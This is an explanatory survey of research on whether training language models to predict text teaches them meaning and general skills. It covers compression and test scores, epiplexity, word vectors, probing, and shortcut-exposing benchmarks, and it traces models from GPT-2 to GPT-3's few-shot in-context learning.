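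The small transformer more than doubled the size of the photographs and speech, so training a transformer on text isn't always enough to produce this ability. Delétang and colleagues attribute it to in-context learning, in which the large models learn the regularities of an image or a recording from the few bytes they have already seen. They think the result is unlikely to come from images or sound encoded as text, though some websites in the training data may have contained them.

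These figures leave out the decoder's copy of the model. At two bytes per parameter, the largest Chinchilla model takes up 140 gigabytes. Including it brings the compressed size of the photographs to 14,048% of the original. Counting the model is fair, because otherwise a decoder could contain the whole file and the compression would appear perfect. Even the smallest model in Greene's tests would save space compared with zstd, a newer alternative to gzip, only on collections larger than about 2.88 gigabytes.

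The model's size matters much less when the text being compressed is the pretraining data. The 405 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes. Its 15 trillion training tokens would fill roughly 60,000 gigabytes at four bytes per token, so counting the parameters adds little more than 1% of the original size to the compressed size.

A method called prequential coding avoids sending the parameters. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first batch of text with this network, both sides train on that batch in exactly the same way, and the sender encodes the next batch with the improved network. The total length of the message is the sum of the losses during training, plus the length of a short program. A network that learns quickly therefore gives a short description of its training data, however many parameters it has.

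### Compression and test scores

The conjecture implies that models that compress better should also be more capable. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this on 31 public base models in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*. They measured how many bits per character each model needed to encode recent web pages, code and mathematics papers that each was unlikely to have seen in training. They compared these figures with the models' average scores on 12 tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics.

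The correlation was −0.93, where −1 would mean that the scores fell in a perfect straight line as the number of bits rose. Scores typically differed from the line by about 3 percentage points. The fit is impressive because the models came from different developers, had different tokenizers and training data, and in two cases departed from the standard transformer design. Developers rely on this kind of relation when they judge base models by their loss, as OpenAI did in its 2026 figures for unseen code.

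However, the correlation depends on how well the text matches the test. Compression of web pages predicted mathematics scores much less accurately than compression of mathematics papers did. Huang and colleagues also excluded three Qwen models from the mathematics comparison because their training data had apparently included some of the test questions. The correlation also does not show that better compression causes higher scores, since larger models with more training tend to improve on both.

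In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) later repeated the comparison with newer code models on the same three Python tests and found no clear relation between compression and scores. This was partly because of how the models formatted their answers. One model gave 136 empty answers on a Python test, but only one after a short round of training on how to present its answers.

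Xuyang and colleagues gave all the models this training and tested them on more programming languages and tasks. They found a strong correlation of −0.956 between the bits a model needed and the logarithm of its score, rather than the score itself. This relation is a curve on which each equal saving in bits multiplies the score by the same factor, so the same saving adds more to the score of a model that already compresses well. They suspect that the earlier straight line was one end of this curve. The relation between compression and ability seems to be real, but its shape depends on the models and tests.

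Some researchers go further and define intelligence partly in terms of compression. *Information Capacity* (2025) measures a model's intelligence by the space its predictions save. This may be a convenient way to rank models, but because it assumes the conjecture, it can't be evidence for it.

### Structure, noise and limited computation

Another objection is that most of the bits in a text may encode trivial detail. Suppose a textbook of 600,000 characters contains one multiplication with a three-digit answer. A model that can't multiply needs about 10 bits to encode the answer, while one that can needs almost none. At 0.6 bits per character, the whole book takes 360,000 bits, so being able to multiply reduces the total by only about 0.003%. Choices between synonyms and the names of people in examples account for far more of the bits.

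The usual explanation is that training covers trillions of tokens, and the same ability helps predict the text in many places. Once a model has learned the common patterns, it has to learn rarer ones for its loss to keep falling. This is plausible, but the loss alone doesn't show which patterns a model has learned.

Finzi and colleagues try to separate structure from random detail with a measure called epiplexity. Classical information theory sets no limit on computation, so it treats the output of a pseudorandom generator as no more than the short key behind it. A real learner without the key can't predict that output at all. For data X and a time limit T, the researchers therefore look for the program P that runs within the limit and minimises

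|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data with its predictions. The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity, or learnable structure. The second term, calculated for that program, is the time-bounded entropy, which covers whatever still looks random. Both depend on how much computation the learner has.

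Data have high epiplexity when a long program predicts them much better than a short one. Random digits have almost none, because no program can do better than guessing. The sequence 010101… also has almost none, because a tiny program describes it. A rough estimate of epiplexity is the area between a network's loss curve during training and its final loss.

In one experiment, researchers trained transformers on cellular automata, which are rows of on-or-off cells that change according to their own state and that of their neighbours. The transformers had to predict the row after 48 steps. Under one rule, the loss fell quickly and then stopped, because the pattern was simple. Under another it never fell, and under a third it kept falling as the network learned more structure. All three rules are about equally short, so classical measures of information hardly distinguish them. But for a learner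 that can't run all the steps, simple rules can produce a lot of useful structure to learn.

The researchers also compared web text, chess games and small colour images. Text had the highest epiplexity and images the lowest. Over 99% of the information in the images was random detail, such as exact pixel values, and even in text, structure was a tiny fraction of the total. The objection is therefore correct that most of the information is trivial detail, but text still had more structure to learn than the other two.

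Epiplexity can also depend on the order of the data. In Shannon's theory, a text contains the same information forwards and backwards, and his player did almost as well guessing backwards, getting 66 of 101 characters right on the first guess, compared with 70 forwards. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games with the final board written either after or before the moves. The board is easy to work out from the moves, but predicting the moves from the board is harder and gave both a higher loss and a higher epiplexity.

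After further training, the models that had seen the board first were about as good as the others at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. So the version of the data that compressed worse produced the more capable model. A low loss on one set of data can therefore reflect easy data as well as good learning. This is consistent with the results of Huang and colleagues, who compared different models on the same text. High epiplexity also doesn't guarantee ability, because a model may learn structure that a later task doesn't need.

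## Early evidence that text prediction learns meaning, 2013 to 2019

Between 2013 and 2019, researchers began to find out which patterns networks learn by predicting text. They gave trained networks other tasks or examined the numbers inside them. These networks were tiny by today's standards, and some of the most influential did not predict the next token.

### Word vectors

*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced word2vec, a method developed at Google that gives every word an embedding, or vector, of up to about a thousand numbers. The method has two versions. One predicts a missing word from the average of the vectors for the four words before it and the four after. The other, skip-gram, uses a single word to predict the words up to ten places away on either side. Both omit the hidden layer that made earlier neural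 language models slow, so they could learn from much more text.

Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, so "France" is close to "Italy". Differences between vectors also carry meaning. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector closest to that of "queen", if the three starting words are excluded.

To measure this ability, Mikolov and colleagues wrote 8,869 questions about relations such as countries and their capitals, and 10,675 about grammar, such as plurals. Only the exact word counted as correct. Skip-gram answered 55% of the first group and 59% of the second correctly. The model most similar to today's language models, a recurrent network that predicted the next word, answered 9% and 36% correctly after training on the same 320 million words.

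Accuracy also improved with scale. On the questions with common words, the averaging version's score rose from 13.4% to 50.4% when the researchers increased both the training text, from 24 million to 783 million words, and the length of the vectors, from 50 to 600 numbers. Increasing just one of the two raised the score to only about 24%.

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, explained what skip-gram learns. They analysed a faster form of training from Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*. For each real pair of neighbouring words, the program also makes k fake pairs by drawing random words, and the network learns to tell real from fake. Its score for a pair is the dot product of two vectors, which means multiplying their matching entries and adding up the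 results. The best possible score is

w · c = log [ #(w, c) × |D| / (#(w) × #(c)) ] − log k

where #(w, c) is how often word w occurs near word c, #(w) and #(c) are how often each occurs in any pair, and |D| is the total number of pairs. The first term is called pointwise mutual information. It measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance.

Suppose that a text has a million word pairs, with "snow" as the word in 1,000 of them and "cold" as the neighbour in 2,000. Chance alone would put them together twice, but they occur together 40 times, which is 20 times as often. With k = 5 fake pairs for each real one, the network is trained on 40 real pairs of "snow" and "cold" and about 10 fake ones. The right odds are therefore 4 to 1, and the best score is log 4, which equals log 20 − log 5.

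Word2vec in effect compresses a large table of co-occurrence counts into short vectors. This compression is exact only if the vectors are long enough to reproduce the whole table. Otherwise, training leaves errors, mostly on rare pairs. This helps explain the method and shows that simple counts of neighbouring words contain a lot of information about meaning.

The analogy scores were less impressive than they looked. Mikolov and colleagues had disclosed that their program could not answer with a word from the question. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) removed this rule and found that 93% of the time the closest word was the one the program had added the difference to, the equivalent of "king" in the royal example. For plurals, choosing that word's nearest neighbour, without adding the difference, was right 70% of the time, because words like "banana"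 and "bananas" are already close together.

The arithmetic still helped, beating this simple alternative in every category and averaging 60% against 24%. But as *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) argued, the differences between pairs of related words are not similar enough to support the literal arithmetic.

### From words to whole reviews

word2vec gives each word the same vector in every sentence, so "play" has one vector for both a theatre play and a play in baseball. Dai and Le (2015), in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, pretrained a whole network rather than only word vectors. They trained an LSTM on unlabelled text, either to predict the next word or to read a document and reproduce it. They then used its weights as the starting point for training on a labelled task, a procedure now called fine-tuning.

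One of the tasks was to decide whether film reviews from the website IMDB were positive or negative. Without pretraining, the network got 13.50% of the test reviews wrong. Pretraining it to predict the next word reduced the error rate to 7.64% according to the paper's table, or 8.98% according to its text. Pretraining it to reproduce the document reduced the error rate to 7.24%. On a smaller collection of single-sentence reviews, pretraining on next-word prediction made the results slightly worse. Dai and Le suspected that this pretraining taught the network only what it needed to predict the next few words.

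*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) gave stronger evidence for next-token prediction. The researchers trained an LSTM variant with 4,096 units to predict the next byte, roughly the next character, in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without any sentiment labels. Training took a month on four graphics processors. They then fixed the network's weights and trained a simple classifier on the values of its units. The classifier labeled 91.8% of a standard set of film-review sentences correctly, compared with 90.2% for the previous best system, a combination of 30 models.

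The value of a single unit rose and fell with the tone of a review. A cut-off on that value alone classified 92.30% of the IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% using all 4,096 units. When the researchers held the unit at a positive value, the network generated mostly favourable reviews, and when they held it at a negative value, it generated complaints.

This result illustrates why prediction might teach meaning. Happy and angry customers use different words, so keeping track of the customer's opinion lowers the loss. However, Radford and colleagues chose the training text to suit the task. The network did poorly at rating how similar in meaning two image captions were. On reviews of local businesses, it did slightly worse than a linear classifier that counted short word sequences. They also could not explain why sentiment was concentrated in one unit.

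### Pretraining spreads in 2018

*Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (Howard and Ruder, 2018) showed that the pretraining text didn't need to resemble the task. Their method, ULMFiT, trained an LSTM to predict words in 28,595 Wikipedia articles, then in text from the task, and finally trained the network on the task's labels. To preserve what the network had already learned, they changed its lower layers more slowly and, in the final stage, added layers to the training one at a time.

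With 100 labelled IMDB reviews, ULMFiT did as well as a network trained from scratch on ten times as many. Given 50,000 unlabelled reviews as well, it matched a network trained from scratch on a hundred times as many labelled reviews. The best ULMFiT result averages a model that reads forwards and one that reads backwards. *Low Resource Text Classification with ULMFit and Backtranslation* (2019) reports the result for the forward model alone.

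| System | Pretraining text | Error on IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM without pretraining | None | 13.50% |
| LSTM with word2vec vectors | IMDB reviews | 10.00% |
| LSTM pretrained on the next word | IMDB reviews | 7.64% |
| Sentiment neuron network, all units | Amazon reviews | 7.12% |
| ULMFiT, forward model | Wikipedia, then IMDB reviews | 5.2% |
| ULMFiT, both directions | Wikipedia, then IMDB reviews | 4.6% |

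The systems differ in other ways too, so pretraining doesn't account for every step down the table.

*Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced ELMo to handle words with several meanings. ELMo combined an LSTM that predicted the next word with one that predicted the previous word, and used their internal states as word vectors, so the vector for "play" depended on the sentence. Adding these vectors to existing systems set new records on all six tasks tested. On one of them, working out who did what to whom, a system with ELMo needed about a tenth as many labelled examples as the same system without it.

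*Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (2018) introduced OpenAI's first GPT model, which was much closer to current practice than earlier models. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer to predict the next token in more than 7,000 unpublished books, then fine-tuned it for each task with few changes to the model. It achieved the best published result on 9 of 12 datasets.

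The researchers also tested the model without pretraining, and its average score on eight tasks fell from 74.7 to 59.9. Replacing the transformer with an LSTM but keeping the pretraining lowered the score only to 69.1, so pretraining mattered more than the architecture.

GPT could do some tasks even before fine-tuning. To classify a film review, for example, the researchers added the word "very" to the end and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. Performance on such tasks rose steadily during pretraining. The researchers suggested that the model learned to do the tasks because this helped it predict text, an idea that OpenAI developed with GPT-2 in 2019.

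### BERT and masked words

Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google argued in *BERT* (2018) against relying on next-token prediction. They considered reading only from left to right a handicap, since the meaning of a word often depends on what follows. They selected 15% of the tokens in each passage, hid most of them, and trained a transformer to predict the originals from the words on both sides. They also trained it to judge whether one passage followed another in the original text.

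A version of BERT about the same size as GPT averaged 79.6 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, against 75.1 for GPT. A version three times as large reached 82.1. The comparison puts next-token prediction at some disadvantage, because BERT's training text included Wikipedia as well as books. Still, most of the evidence at the time favoured predicting masked words for classifying a text or finding an answer in it.

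Masking has two drawbacks that hardly showed up on these tasks. BERT gets a training signal from only 15% of the tokens in each pass, while a next-token predictor gets one from nearly all of them. Masked predictions also don't combine through the chain rule into a probability for a whole text, which makes BERT poorly suited to generating text.

### What probes can show

Good scores after fine-tuning do not show how much a network had learned beforehand. Researchers therefore used probes, which are small models trained to read a particular property from a network's internal vectors while the network's weights stay fixed. Peters and colleagues used simple probes on ELMo. One identified parts of speech with 97.3% accuracy, close to the best specialised systems. Another chose between the dictionary senses of a word and scored 69.0, only slightly better than the 65.9 from always choosing the first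 sense listed.

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for entire sentence structures. Linguists draw a sentence as a tree that links each word to the word it depends on. In "The dog near the trees barks", "barks" is one step from "dog" but two steps from "trees", even though "trees" is right beside it. The probe estimates the number of steps between words u and v as

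d(u, v) = ‖B(h_u − h_v)‖²

where h_u and h_v are the network's vectors for the two words, and B is a matrix that the probe learns from sentences with known trees. The same B has to work for every sentence. As *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) explains, a standard algorithm can then turn the estimated distances into a tree.

With ELMo and BERT, this method recovered roughly four-fifths of the links, while the best baseline recovered about three-fifths. Neither network had seen a tree during pretraining, so they had evidently learned a good deal of grammar from text. The distances don't show the type or direction of each link, which *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) tried to fix. Researchers still use the method, for example in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026).

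A successful probe shows that a network contains information in a form that a simple model can extract, but not that the network uses it. The probe may also have learned the task from its labelled examples instead of extracting what the network had learned. In 2019, Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this by giving each word a random label and training the same probe to predict those labels. If the probe learns the random labels well too, its score on the real task is weak evidence about the network.

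A probe may also rely on something other than the property it is meant to detect. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) tested syntax probes on grammatical nonsense like Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". The probes did worse than on ordinary sentences, which suggests that some of their success came from the meanings of the words. The sentiment neuron is stronger evidence in this respect, because changing its value changed what the network wrote.

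Petroni and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, tested factual knowledge without training a probe. They gave BERT sentences with a blank, such as "Dante was born in ___", and its first choice was right for about a third of a large set of facts from Wikipedia. This was impressive for a model that nobody had trained to answer questions, but Poerner and colleagues pointed out later that year that some of the facts were easy to guess. For example, BERT could infer from a person's Italian-sounding name that they spoke Italian.

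### Tests that exposed shortcuts

Other researchers asked whether models got high scores for the right reasons. In natural language inference, a popular task, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models often answered yes because both sentences contained the same words. They wrote sentence pairs for which this shortcut fails. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor".

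BERT got 84% on the usual test after fine-tuning, but less than 20% on pairs like this one, where guessing would give 50%. It did much better once the researchers added similar pairs to the fine-tuning data. BERT could therefore learn the distinction, but the original fine-tuning data rarely required it.

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) found a similar problem in a test of reasoning. Each question gives a claim, a reason for it and two possible assumptions, and the task is to choose the assumption that makes the argument work. BERT's best score was 77%, just below the untrained human average of 80%. But it scored up to 71% when given only the two assumptions.

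BERT had done better than guessing because words such as "not" appeared more often in the correct assumption. Niven and Kao added a second version of each question, with the claim negated and the correct answer swapped, so that these words no longer helped. BERT's accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing.

### The evidence at the end of 2019

The shortcut tests mainly discredited high scores on flawed datasets. They did not refute the evidence from the sentiment neuron or from GPT's large gain over an identical network without pretraining. By 2019, the evidence suggested that predicting text teaches a network a lot about word meaning, grammar and tone, along with some facts, and that this greatly reduces the need for labeled examples. There was little evidence yet that these models could reason reliably about what they read, or that next-token prediction worked better than filling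 in missing words.

Today's leading models easily handle sentence pairs like the one about the doctor and the actor, and can explain why one sentence does not follow from the other. Post-training contributes to this, and the original test questions have been public for years.

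## Text prediction as training on many tasks at once

Most systems in 2018 needed labelled examples of a task before they could do it. OpenAI introduced GPT-2 to show that these examples might be unnecessary. Radford, Wu and colleagues argued in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019) that predicting varied web pages already trains a model on many tasks, so a user only has to write a prompt for the one they want.

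### Tasks written as text

A system built for a single task, such as translation, estimates p(output | input), the probability of each possible output given the input. A general system must also take the task into account, so it estimates p(output | input, task). Some earlier systems had special components for this, but words can also specify the task. For example, a translation exercise can be written as the instruction "translate to French" followed by an English text and its French translation.

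When a translation exercise is written out as text, next-token prediction counts the loss on every token, including the French tokens that supervised translation training would use. A model that predicts the whole sequence as well as possible therefore also predicts the translation as well as possible.

This shows that the two kinds of training have the same ideal result, but not that a real model will get close to it. In preliminary experiments, Radford and colleagues found that large enough models could learn several tasks this way, though much more slowly than with direct supervision.

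The exercises on web pages are usually looser than these. One page in GPT-2's training data quoted a Canadian politician's French sentence, "Mentez mentez, il en restera toujours quelque chose", then continued with "which translates as" and an English version. A model that has learned some French can predict the English version much better than one that hasn't. People on internet forums often write "TL;DR", short for "too long; didn't read", before a brief summary of a long post, so predicting the text that follows is an exercise in summarising.

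### What GPT-2 could do

To collect many such examples, the researchers built WebText from pages linked on Reddit. They started with 45 million links, and after cleaning the data and removing duplicates, they had slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. They left out Wikipedia because many tests use it. They then trained four transformers with 117 million, 345 million, 762 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and named the largest GPT-2.

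The tests were zero-shot, which here means that the model had no training on the task and its weights stayed fixed. These are some of GPT-2's results:

| Task | Measure | GPT-2 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the last word of a passage | Accuracy | 63% | 59% for the best earlier system |
| Work out what a pronoun refers to | Accuracy | 71% | About 64% for the best earlier system |
| Answer questions about a document | Overlap with people's answers (F1) | 55 | 89 for people |
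| Summarise news articles | Overlap with reference summaries (ROUGE) | 21.4 | 21.0 for three random sentences |
| Translate French into English | Overlap with reference translations (BLEU) | 11.5 | 33.5 for the best system trained without paired texts |
| Answer factual questions | Exact matches | 4.1% | 30–50% for systems that search documents |

GPT-2 was best at tasks similar to next-token prediction. It also predicted text better than the best earlier models on seven of eight standard datasets, without training on any of them.

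The summaries were poor and often confused details, such as how many cars were in a crash. But the researchers had asked for them only by adding "TL;DR:" after the article, and the score fell by 6.4 points without it, so the model had evidently learned what the phrase usually introduces.

For translation, the prompt included a few example pairs, a technique that GPT-3 made famous a year later. The French result is surprising because the researchers had tried to remove non-English pages from WebText. A language detector found only 10 megabytes of French in it, about 500 times less than earlier systems of this kind typically used. GPT-2 did much worse from English to French, scoring 5, probably because it had so little French text to learn from.

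Size helped on factual questions, where the smallest model got no more than 1% right. GPT-2 got 63% right on the 1% of questions where it was most confident. The questions were also hard for people. Alec Radford, who had considered himself good at trivia, tried 100 of them and got 14 to 17 right, depending on how generously his answers are marked.

Radford and colleagues described this performance as far from usable in practice. Their results were still good evidence for the argument, because scores on very different tasks improved with model size even though nobody had trained the models for any of them.

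### How a smooth average can hide separate skills

If prediction teaches many tasks, the loss is an average over all of them, and a change in one can be almost invisible. Suppose that a model has an average loss of 3 bits per token and that one token in 10,000 depends on a rare skill, such as converting dates between calendars. Without the skill, the model gives the right token a probability of about 1/1,000, which costs 10 bits. With the skill, the probability is close to 1 and the cost is close to zero. Mastering the skill therefore lowers the average loss by

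10 bits × 1/10,000 = 0.001 bits

The loss falls from 3 to 2.999 bits, while the model goes from nearly always failing at these conversions to nearly always getting them right. Training can still teach the skill, because a batch of a million tokens contains about 100 whose prediction depends on it. A thousand such skills would together lower the loss by one bit. If the model learned them at different times, the loss curve would look smooth.

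Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a theory. They suppose that a model's abilities consist of separate units, or quanta, each of which it either has or lacks. Models learn the most frequently useful units first, and the k-th unit helps with a fraction of tokens proportional to k^(−(α+1)), where α is a positive number. After a model has learned n units, the loss that it could still remove is the sum over all the units it lacks, which gives

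L(n) − L(∞) ∝ n^(−α)

where L(∞) is the loss once it has learned them all. This is a power law, the kind of curve that researchers observe when they train larger models. If each unit takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the model's size. For the public Pythia models, α was about 0.083, so doubling the number of units would remove only about 6% of the remaining avoidable loss.

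The theory worked well on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a network had to decide whether a particular set of three bits, out of 100, contained an odd number of ones. The networks learned each subtask abruptly, generally learning the more frequent ones first, but the average loss fell smoothly.

On real text, the loss on some tokens dropped at one size of Pythia model, but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that tokens of this second kind depend on several units at once, though they concede that gradual learning might be a simpler explanation. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory also usually underestimates how quickly the loss falls during training.

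*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, June 2026) provides better evidence, from real text. It covers more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens. The researchers tracked the loss on individual tokens in context and fitted an S-shaped curve to each. Typically the loss stayed high, dropped over a fairly short period and then levelled off. For a given token, the drop came at about the same point in runs that started from different random weights.

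These drops had similar shapes, so the overall curve depended mainly on how many tokens the model was learning at each stage. It learned many early and progressively fewer later. The researchers then used these timings to give more weight to training documents with many tokens that the model was due to learn soon, and the loss on held-out text fell 11% faster.

The experiments show that a smooth average can come from many separate, localised improvements in a real language model. A good fit to an S-shaped curve doesn't prove that learning is all-or-nothing, because such a curve can be steep or shallow. The timing of a drop also doesn't identify the skill behind it.

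### Combinations of skills

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, asked why a tiny fall in loss can accompany a large gain in ability. Part of the answer is that most of the loss is irreducible. They used a formula fitted to the Chinchilla models, which gives a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens a loss of about 1.86 in natural-log units, of which 1.61 is irreducible. Multiplying both parameters and tokens by ten lowers the loss by less than 7%, to 1.73, but halves the reducible part, from 0.25 to 0.12.

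Misunderstandings contribute to the avoidable part of a model's prediction loss. One example is a sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A reader knows that "they" means the councilmen. If the question "Who feared violence?" follows, a model that assigns both groups equal probability incurs one bit of loss on the answer, while a person incurs none.

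In the theory, understanding a passage requires a random set of skills, and the model's mistakes on questions like this one rise and fall with its avoidable loss. Arora and Goyal prove that halving the avoidable loss extends the model's earlier guarantee for single skills to pairs of skills, and halving it again extends the guarantee to groups of four.

With 10,000 basic skills, there are about 400 trillion groups of four, far too many for each to appear in the training text. A model that was competent at even a tenth of these groups would have to combine skills in ways it had never seen. This is a good answer to the claim that language models can only repeat their training data, but it assumes that the scaling formula holds and that skills are mixed randomly. The theory also does not cover questions unlike the training text.

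### Test questions in the training data

Zero-shot scores mean little if the answers were in the training text. Radford and colleagues checked this by searching WebText for eight-word sequences from the tests. On average, 3.2% of the sequences in the language-modelling tests also appeared in WebText, while 5.9% appeared in the tests' own training sets. When they removed every overlapping example from the last-word test, GPT-2's accuracy fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. On questions about documents, the overlap added at most about one point to GPT-2's score of 55. So this kind of contamination explains very little of GPT-2's performance.

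Outsiders can't make the same check on leading commercial models, because their training data are secret. One alternative is to test models on material that is scarce everywhere. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) consists of programming problems in five obscure languages. Python has from 340 to more than 60,000 times as many public code repositories as each of these languages.

Training text can also improve a model's score on a test even if it contains none of the test's questions. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 3.4 billion parameters on different corpora. On all ten tests, models did better when the word frequencies in their corpus were closer to those in the test. They then selected documents from one corpus to match the vocabulary of seven tests. Accuracy on those seven rose steadily as the match improved, but accuracy on four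 others showed no such trend. So at least for small models, part of a test score reflects how closely the training text resembles the test.

### Common tasks and rare ones

The multitask argument implies that a model gets more practice at common tasks than at rare ones. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect on arithmetic with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and public training data. Given two worked examples, GPT-J got 36% of multiplications right, but its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher for the most frequent tenth of numbers than for the least frequent tenth. It was over 20 points better at multiplying by 24 than by 23, although even the rarer numbers appeared millions of times in its training data.

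Frequent numbers are often small or round, which makes them easier to multiply, so frequency may not explain the whole gap. Still, a model that had learned the general procedure probably wouldn't do so much worse with 23 than with 24.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) predicted such effects from the training objective in *Embers of autoregression* and tested five well-known models. One task was to decode a cipher that moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 got 51% right when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one, even though the procedure was the same. When reversing lists of words, it got 97% right for likely answers and 53% for unlikely ones. It also did worse on rare versions of a task, such as an unusual variant of Pig Latin. The researchers used simple prompts and did not claim that models were incapable of the harder cases.

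Experiments that control how often each task appears give stronger evidence. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) added artificial tasks, such as addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock, to ordinary pretraining text at chosen rates. Small models used their capacity for frequent tasks and failed at rare ones, while larger models also retained the rare ones. The Decoder reported in *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills that small ones miss* that some small models could not reliably learn a rare task even with extremely long training.

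Frequency therefore seems to matter less as models grow. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) similarly found that larger models' probabilities followed word frequency less closely. But rare words can still lower accuracy on basic grammar. In *FreqBLiMP* (2026), the average accuracy of seven base models on one test of passive sentences fell from 80% with common words to 66% with very rare ones, though it rose slightly on another construction.

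These results support the idea that text prediction is practice at many tasks, since more practice leads to better performance. They are evidence against the stronger claim that practice on common cases reliably teaches a procedure that works equally well on rare ones.

### Frequency effects in reasoning models

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy's group tested whether these effects persist in o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Such models are trained with reinforcement learning to write out a chain of thought. o1-preview was much better than earlier models at rare versions of tasks. When forming acronyms, it got 99.9% right using the second letter of each word, compared with 100% using the usual first letter.

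But o1 used far more reasoning tokens on the unusual acronyms. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. When the researchers made a sorting task harder by choosing words that all began with "i", o1 was clearly better at sorting them in alphabetical order than in reverse.

*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) found related problems in two open reasoning models. QwQ-32B failed on the same kind of cipher when the text consisted of random nonsense words. DeepSeek-R1 decoded its example correctly, but only after repeatedly flagging the answer as possibly wrong because it made no sense in English. When asked to encode a message, R1 wrote correct intermediate steps but gave the wrong final answer.

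*WUGNECTIVES* (2025) tested whether models could use words such as "because" to infer things about invented entities, and found that frequency alone did not explain the differences in performance. All these reasoning models are much weaker than current ones, so their error rates are out of date. The o1 results suggest that future tests should measure how much computation a model uses as well as its accuracy, since it can get rare cases right but need more computation to do so.

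### Skills that appear only after post-training

A base model may have a skill without using it reliably, as GPT-2's need for the prompt "TL;DR:" to summarize text shows. Supporters of the multitask argument can reply that post-training mostly makes existing skills easier to use. Instruction tuning is much shorter than pretraining, and in *WUGNECTIVES* the instruction-tuned models barely outperformed the base models.

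This reply works less well for reinforcement learning. In the same study, the reasoning-trained version of one model did better than its base version. According to *Reasoning models beginning with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 transformed the industry*, o1-preview scored 43 percentage points higher on a mathematics competition than GPT-4o, its predecessor without this training. Reinforcement learning needs a model that sometimes succeeds, because otherwise there is nothing to reward, and pretraining supplies that starting point. But with a gain this large, the final ability is hard to attribute to text prediction alone.

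## In-context learning: does pretraining produce a general learner?

Post-training changes a base model's weights to make its skills easier to use. A few worked examples in the prompt can have a similar effect without changing the weights. If examples can also teach a model tasks that weren't in its training text, pretraining has produced a method of learning as well as a store of facts and skills.

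In-context learning is easy to confuse with recall. A model that completes "The capital of France is" recalls a fact from its weights. Given "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", it uses the examples to recognise that it should translate, but it learned the French words in pretraining. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) uses a task that requires more learning from the prompt. The prompt labels complaints "bar" and pleasant remarks "foo", and the model has to label a new sentence. The model can learn to recognise complaints in pretraining, but it has to learn what "bar" means from the prompt.

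Fine-tuning could teach the same labels, usually with thousands of examples, and would store them in the weights.

### GPT-3's few-shot results

GPT-2 had shown some of this ability in 2019. A year later, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested it at a much larger scale with OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2. They gave it tasks with no examples, one example, or as many as would fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

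| Task | No examples | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer trivia questions | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Complete analogies from a college entrance exam | 53.7 | 59.1 | 65.2 |
| Remove symbols inserted into a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Restore a word whose letters have been rotated | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Restore a word spelled backwards | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Examples helped GPT-3 only a little with trivia, where the answer has to come from the weights, but far more with artificial puzzles, such as turning "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" into "succession". Brown and colleagues argued that GPT-3 seemed to learn these puzzles from the prompt, because it could hardly do them without examples and the puzzles were unlikely to appear in its training text. The examples may also have clarified an odd instruction, so some of the gain may not be new learning.

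With examples, GPT-3 also got 80.2% of three-digit additions right. Only 17 of the 2,000 test problems appeared in its training text, and its mistakes included failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was calculating.

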